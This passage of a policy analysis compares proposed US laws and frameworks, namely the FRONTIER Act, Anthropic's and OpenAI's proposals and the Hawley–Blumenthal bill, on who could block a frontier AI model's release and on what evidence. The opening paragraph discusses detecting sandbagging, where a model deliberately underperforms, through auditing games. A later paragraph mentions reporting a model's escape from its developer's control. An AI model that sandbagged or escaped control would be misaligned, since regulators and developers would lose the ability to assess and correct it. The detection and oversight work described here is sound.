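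One research team could train models with a hidden, harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability, mix them with ordinary models and ask several testers to find them without conferring. AISI has already run a similar exercise, an "auditing game" that compared ten methods of detecting *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Detection is probably easier or harder in such exercises than with a real model, so they would not give the true error rate. But they could show which tests fail on the same models, which regulators need to know before they pay for a second reviewer.

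## Proposed laws that would let a government block a model

Testing a model protects the public only if someone can act on the results. Four American proposals set out who could do so: a House bill called the FRONTIER Act, a framework from Anthropic, a blueprint from OpenAI, and a Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework would let the government stop a dangerous release, while OpenAI's blueprint and the Senate bill would mainly give officials more information. None of the four would make developers wait for an official to judge a model safe before releasing it.

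| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint (as reported) | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If officials do nothing | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead once the deadline for evaluation passes | Release goes ahead if the developer has cooperated with testing |
| Who can block | The Commerce Secretary | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | Nobody | Nobody, on grounds of danger |
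| On what evidence | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | One of four listed violations | None would be enough | Failure to take part or hand over material |
| For how long | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Until the developer corrects the violation | Not applicable | Until the developer cooperates |
| Appeal | A Commerce Department hearing, then a federal court | Fast court review, or a court decides first | Not applicable | None specified |

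### The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office. Under the House text, a developer could release a model whenever it chose, as long as it published a report on it by the day of release. Larger developers would also have to file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee before they could lawfully develop or deploy a frontier model. The bill gives officials no power to turn down a developer because its model is dangerous, though the filing and fee requirement resembles a permit.

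The largest developers would have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses. It could see unredacted records and question staff. At least every six months, it would report on whether the company's precautions were adequate, including those for models used only internally. The verifier could not stop a release itself. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

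The Secretary could act on that referral or on other evidence. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and could last 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a written finding with facts and reasons, and would last 90 days. Renewing it would require a new finding based on the facts at that time.

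An order could cover a whole model or only certain users and uses. The Secretary could, for example, close a model to the public while hospitals kept access. By default, an order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by releasing a lightly altered copy.

The time limits matter when officials lose interest or run out of staff. Under the bill, a blocked model returns to the market unless the Secretary acts again, whereas an open-ended ban would last until somebody lifted it. A provisional order followed by a final one could still hold a model back for 135 days before the first renewal, which would use up about three quarters of a six-month lead over competitors.

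The bill puts the burden of proof on the government only at the hearing on a provisional order. A developer could ask for this hearing within ten days of the order, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to rule and would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. But an officer chosen by the Secretary could run the hearing. A developer that challenged a final order in court would have to show that the order was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Judges could not normally review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, so a shutdown like the 19-day one in June could end before any judge considered it.

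The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this means the risk must exist now, but the catastrophe could be years away. Developers would surely argue for a narrower reading. Before making a finding, the Secretary must also apply any relevant testing methods the department has published. The Secretary would have no such duty if the department published none, which gives the department a reason to keep its methods secret.

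Developers would not have to tell the government about a release in advance. The report on a new model can come out on the same day as the model. Officials might still learn of a danger beforehand from a verifier, a whistleblower, voluntary testing or an incident report. Large developers would also have to send officials summaries of the risks from internal use, normally at least every three months. But a new model could come out between summaries, and smaller developers would not have to send summaries or hire a verifier.

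*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, points out that officials would hear about many more incidents than they could act on. A developer would have to report a model's escape from its control within 72 hours, even if the escape hurt nobody. This rule would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack, which California's SB 53 may have missed. To stop the model, however, the Secretary would need to find a risk large enough to meet the bill's definition of a catastrophe. That limit is reasonable for an emergency power, but it leaves the government little to do about a series of smaller accidents except collect reports and fine companies that don't file them.

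### Reducing several federal vetoes to one

Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. This exclusivity would reduce the kind of hold-up shown in Buchanan and Yoon's car park example, because a developer would no longer have to satisfy Commerce, the Pentagon and the White House separately.

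The protection has a large gap because it applies only to restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. The June letter to Anthropic relied on the risk that foreign military-intelligence users would obtain the models. A future Secretary could use the same export power and describe the danger as serious but not catastrophic. To argue that catastrophe was the real reason, the developer would have to prove an unstated motive. An official could thus face fewer limits by claiming a smaller danger. Congress could fix this by extending exclusivity to any restriction on domestic release that is based on a model's capabilities, while keeping ordinary controls on shipping weights abroad.

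The bill's exclusivity would not bind state courts, because states could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, such as the unfair-competition law behind the November lawsuit in San Francisco. A judge there could order a developer to stop even if the Commerce Secretary saw no danger. The bill would therefore leave one federal veto on this ground, alongside any orders from state judges.

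### What states would lose

States could no longer adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of the clause's targets. States would keep their power over other matters, including child protection and state governments' own use of AI.

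A state could not set up its own permission regime either, because the bill treats outside approval as a form of auditing. A rule like New York's abandoned ban on unreasonably dangerous releases might survive, because it requires no disclosure, audit or report, but a developer could argue that it conflicted with the federal system.

The order in which the provisions take effect is a more immediate problem. The bill sets no delay for the limits on state law, but Commerce would have 180 days to set up incident reporting, and large developers would have a year to publish safety frameworks. The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after Commerce licensed the first verifier with the capacity to take on a client. California could therefore lose its power to enforce SB 53 several months before the federal replacement was operating.

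The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned of this kind of gap in June, since the evaluation methods and certified assessors that a federal system would need do not yet exist. Even a supporter of the July bill, quoted by Capitol Releases, wanted state laws to stay in force until their replacements were ready. Congress could close the gap by starting each limit on the states when the matching federal duty begins.

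The sponsors' first draft would have limited state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version has no end date. LawAI, a legal research group, opposed the draft but thought a similar bill with narrower limits on states and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

### Anthropic's options for an agency or a court

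The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published in June offers legislators a range of choices instead of a single design. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency could act against such a company in four situations:

- The company has not completed or published the required safety documents or independent evaluation.
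- The evaluator was not qualified or not independent enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
- The company's risk assessment or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, stop the company from releasing further models until it corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already on sale. The rule about time and access would be a useful addition to the FRONTIER Act. Government testers in Britain had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Under this framework, an evaluator given so little time could report this, which would give the agency a reason to intervene.

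One optional safeguard would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the danger. This would stop an official from inventing a risk to punish a company, but it would also bind the agency to a private evaluator's mistakes. If government scientists found that a model could help make a biological weapon and the evaluator had missed it, the agency would have no violation to act on. A better rule would let the agency act on its own tests if it gave the results to the company and the evaluator and answered their objections in writing.

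Another option would require the agency to persuade a court before it could impose any remedy. The model would stay available during the case, so delay would work against the government instead of the developer. For an imminent catastrophe, the framework suggests either a fast-tracked lawsuit or a temporary remedy that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. It leaves the number of days to legislators, although the choice between five days and 50 would largely determine how strong the power was.

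Anthropic also proposes that the agency hold all models of equal capability to the same standard. That rule would have helped the company in June, when it argued that rivals' models could find the same vulnerabilities. Its position on state law is stricter than the House bill's. It opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's framework, and it would not let compliance with federal rules protect a developer from state lawsuits. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that publishing safety practices is no longer enough because capabilities are advancing so fast.

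### Compulsory testing without a power to refuse

OpenAI's June blueprint would reportedly require federal evaluation but give the evaluators no power to block a model. The developer would have to wait for the evaluation, but could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. By contrast, under the 1938 drug law, the FDA also faced a deadline but could stop a drug by objecting in time.

Compulsory testing would still improve on current practice, which lets companies keep government testers out, as Anthropic did in Britain in September. Officials could warn the operators of power grids or hospitals before a model's release. But companies test more thoroughly when a regulator can refuse the product, as Carpenter and Ezell point out about drug trials. A developer that knew it could launch a model whatever the tests found would have less reason to assign its best engineers to help evaluators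 or to fix the problems.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate, would prohibit deployment unless the developer takes part in an Energy Department testing programme and supplies the information officials request. The department would test each system for dangers such as loss of control and give the developer a formal report. The bill contains no safety standard that a system must meet, so a developer could lawfully release a model that had failed every test.

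Release could still depend on approval in practice, because the bill does not define participation and sets no time limit for the tests. If the department decided that a developer had not participated until its tests were finished, a backlog would block releases as it does under a permission regime. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blogger's analysis of the bill, calls it a de facto regulatory scheme and notes that the bill provides no new funding, which makes a backlog more likely.

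The sponsors also meant the programme to lead to stronger controls. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options for controlling superintelligence, up to nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The penalty for deploying without complying starts at $1 million a day, which alone would not deter a large developer. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $10 million a day for violating an emergency order. Violating one wilfully can also bring up to ten years in prison, which executives would probably fear more than the fine.

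### A kill switch and two new bodies

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security an emergency shutdown power, adding a second federal veto to the one in the FRONTIER Act. If Congress passed both, the departments could go to court over which of them had the power, because the House bill would override any other authority to stop a model for imminent catastrophic risk unless the other law expressly refers to it.

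Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry-funded standards body. The Treasury has reportedly proposed an AI agency under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The regulation of American stockbrokers already combines the two ideas. Brokers pay for a private regulator that can discipline them, and the Commission supervises that regulator and hears appeals. Industry money would let an AI body pay enough to hire good testers, but the body's independence would depend on whether companies could cut its budget or choose its leaders. Neither idea would create a veto point unless the new body could also order a company to delay releasing a model.

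### A warning ten days before launch

To see the differences, suppose a verifier concludes on 1 March that a model due for release on 11 March could help criminals shut down hospital networks. The developer thinks its safeguards are good enough and wants to release it on time.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier must first decide whether the danger is an imminent catastrophic risk. If it is, the Commerce Secretary learns of it by 4 March and has a week to decide. If he serves a provisional order on 10 March and the developer requests a hearing that day, the Secretary must rule by 9 April. The provisional order lapses a week after that ruling unless he issues a final order, which could keep the model off the market into July. The developer could challenge the final order in court, but the model would stay blocked unless a judge suspended the order.

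If the verifier instead called the danger serious but not imminent, it would send a supplemental report to the company and Commerce by 8 March. The company would have a week to respond and the verifier another week to comment, so the model would launch before the exchange was finished. The outcome would therefore depend largely on how one private organisation interpreted "imminent".

If Commerce is short of staff, the model will most likely come out on 11 March. A hurried Secretary could still issue a provisional order, which needs no technical assessment. But if his staff could not complete the hearing the developer had requested, he could not issue a final order. The provisional order would lapse on 24 April, and he could not issue another on the same facts. A staff shortage could therefore cause a false approval or a six-week delay based on weak evidence, but not an indefinite delay.

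Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator's finding would be the agency's main ground for action. But the framework refers to the risk from models "as deployed", and on 1 March the company has not deployed this one. If legislators wrote the rule to cover planned releases, the agency could either prohibit the launch or ask a court to do so, depending on which power legislators had chosen to give it. A court would have ten days to consider a technical dispute. If the agency was too busy to act, the model would come out, but the company would risk a fine tied to its worldwide revenue for ignoring the warning, which might persuade it to wait.

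Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer would decide whether to release a model. Federal evaluators could confirm that the model was dangerous and tell hospitals to prepare, but if they were short of staff, it would be released without their results.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would also let a developer that had cooperated decide whether to deploy its model. The Energy Department could ask for more information, which the company would legally have to provide. If officials then took three months to read it, the developer could argue that it had cooperated, while the department could argue that the evaluation was still under way. The bill does not settle who would be right, so a cautious company would probably wait.

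### Objections to a power to block

Small companies often fear that safety rules will protect large ones. The House bill mostly avoids this by requiring a verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. But its thresholds may exempt too many companies. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but earned only $40 million would fall into the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework or pay for an audit. Anthropic's framework would cover that laboratory, because high spending on research and development is enough. Revenue has little to do with what a model can do, so a legislator worried about danger as well as competition should prefer Anthropic's rule.

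The companies proposing these rules have an interest in them. Anthropic already publishes detailed documents on its models, so a duty to do so would burden it less than some rivals. OpenAI would lose little from testing that could never stop a launch. The proposals may still be sound despite these motives, but clauses that would hurt the proposer deserve more trust. Fines tied to worldwide revenue and continued exposure to state lawsuits could hurt Anthropic, so self-interest explains them less well than it explains the publication duties.

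Private verifiers raise a similar concern, because the developer would choose and pay them. The House bill discourages leniency by putting a verifier's licence at risk if a model it verified proves unsafe, unless the verifier had reported the problem. But the bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits, so a careless one would risk its business but not its owners' other assets. Anthropic suggests the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Random assignment would protect evaluators' independence better than disclosure rules, because a developer could not reward a lenient firm by hiring it again.

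A president could also use the power to punish a company he disliked. The FRONTIER Act would improve on the June letter, because the Secretary would have to explain each order, send it to Congress within three days and publish final orders. But the Secretary, whom the president can dismiss, would make the decision alone. The Secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but could ignore the advice. A provisional order could also harm a company without being published or reviewed by a court. The simplest remedy would be to let a judge review provisional orders within a few days. This would barely slow the government, since the order could remain in force during the review.

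The procedure would cause little delay in an emergency, because a provisional order can take effect at once. Most of the delay would come earlier, while nobody had recognised the danger or told the Secretary. A late order could still limit the harm from a model that runs on the developer's computers, but it would not bind people who had already downloaded published weights. Legislators could therefore require developers to give notice before publishing a frontier model's weights, even if other releases needed none.

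### Prospects after the November elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Bills that Congress has not passed expire when its term ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the AI Kill Switch Act would have to reintroduce them. The proposals from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hassabis and the Treasury would each need a sponsor and legislative text.

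Democrats won both houses in November and will decide which bills get a vote, but they would need Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majorities that override a presidential veto. President Trump still opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour a light-touch law.

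The FRONTIER Act is the most likely starting point, because it already has sponsors in both parties and by default lets developers release models without approval. Its limits on state laws might appeal to a president who dislikes regulation, but its exclusivity would also restrict his power over developers. Democrats have less reason than before to accept those limits as they stand, since the three state laws named in the bill's summary come from states their party governs.
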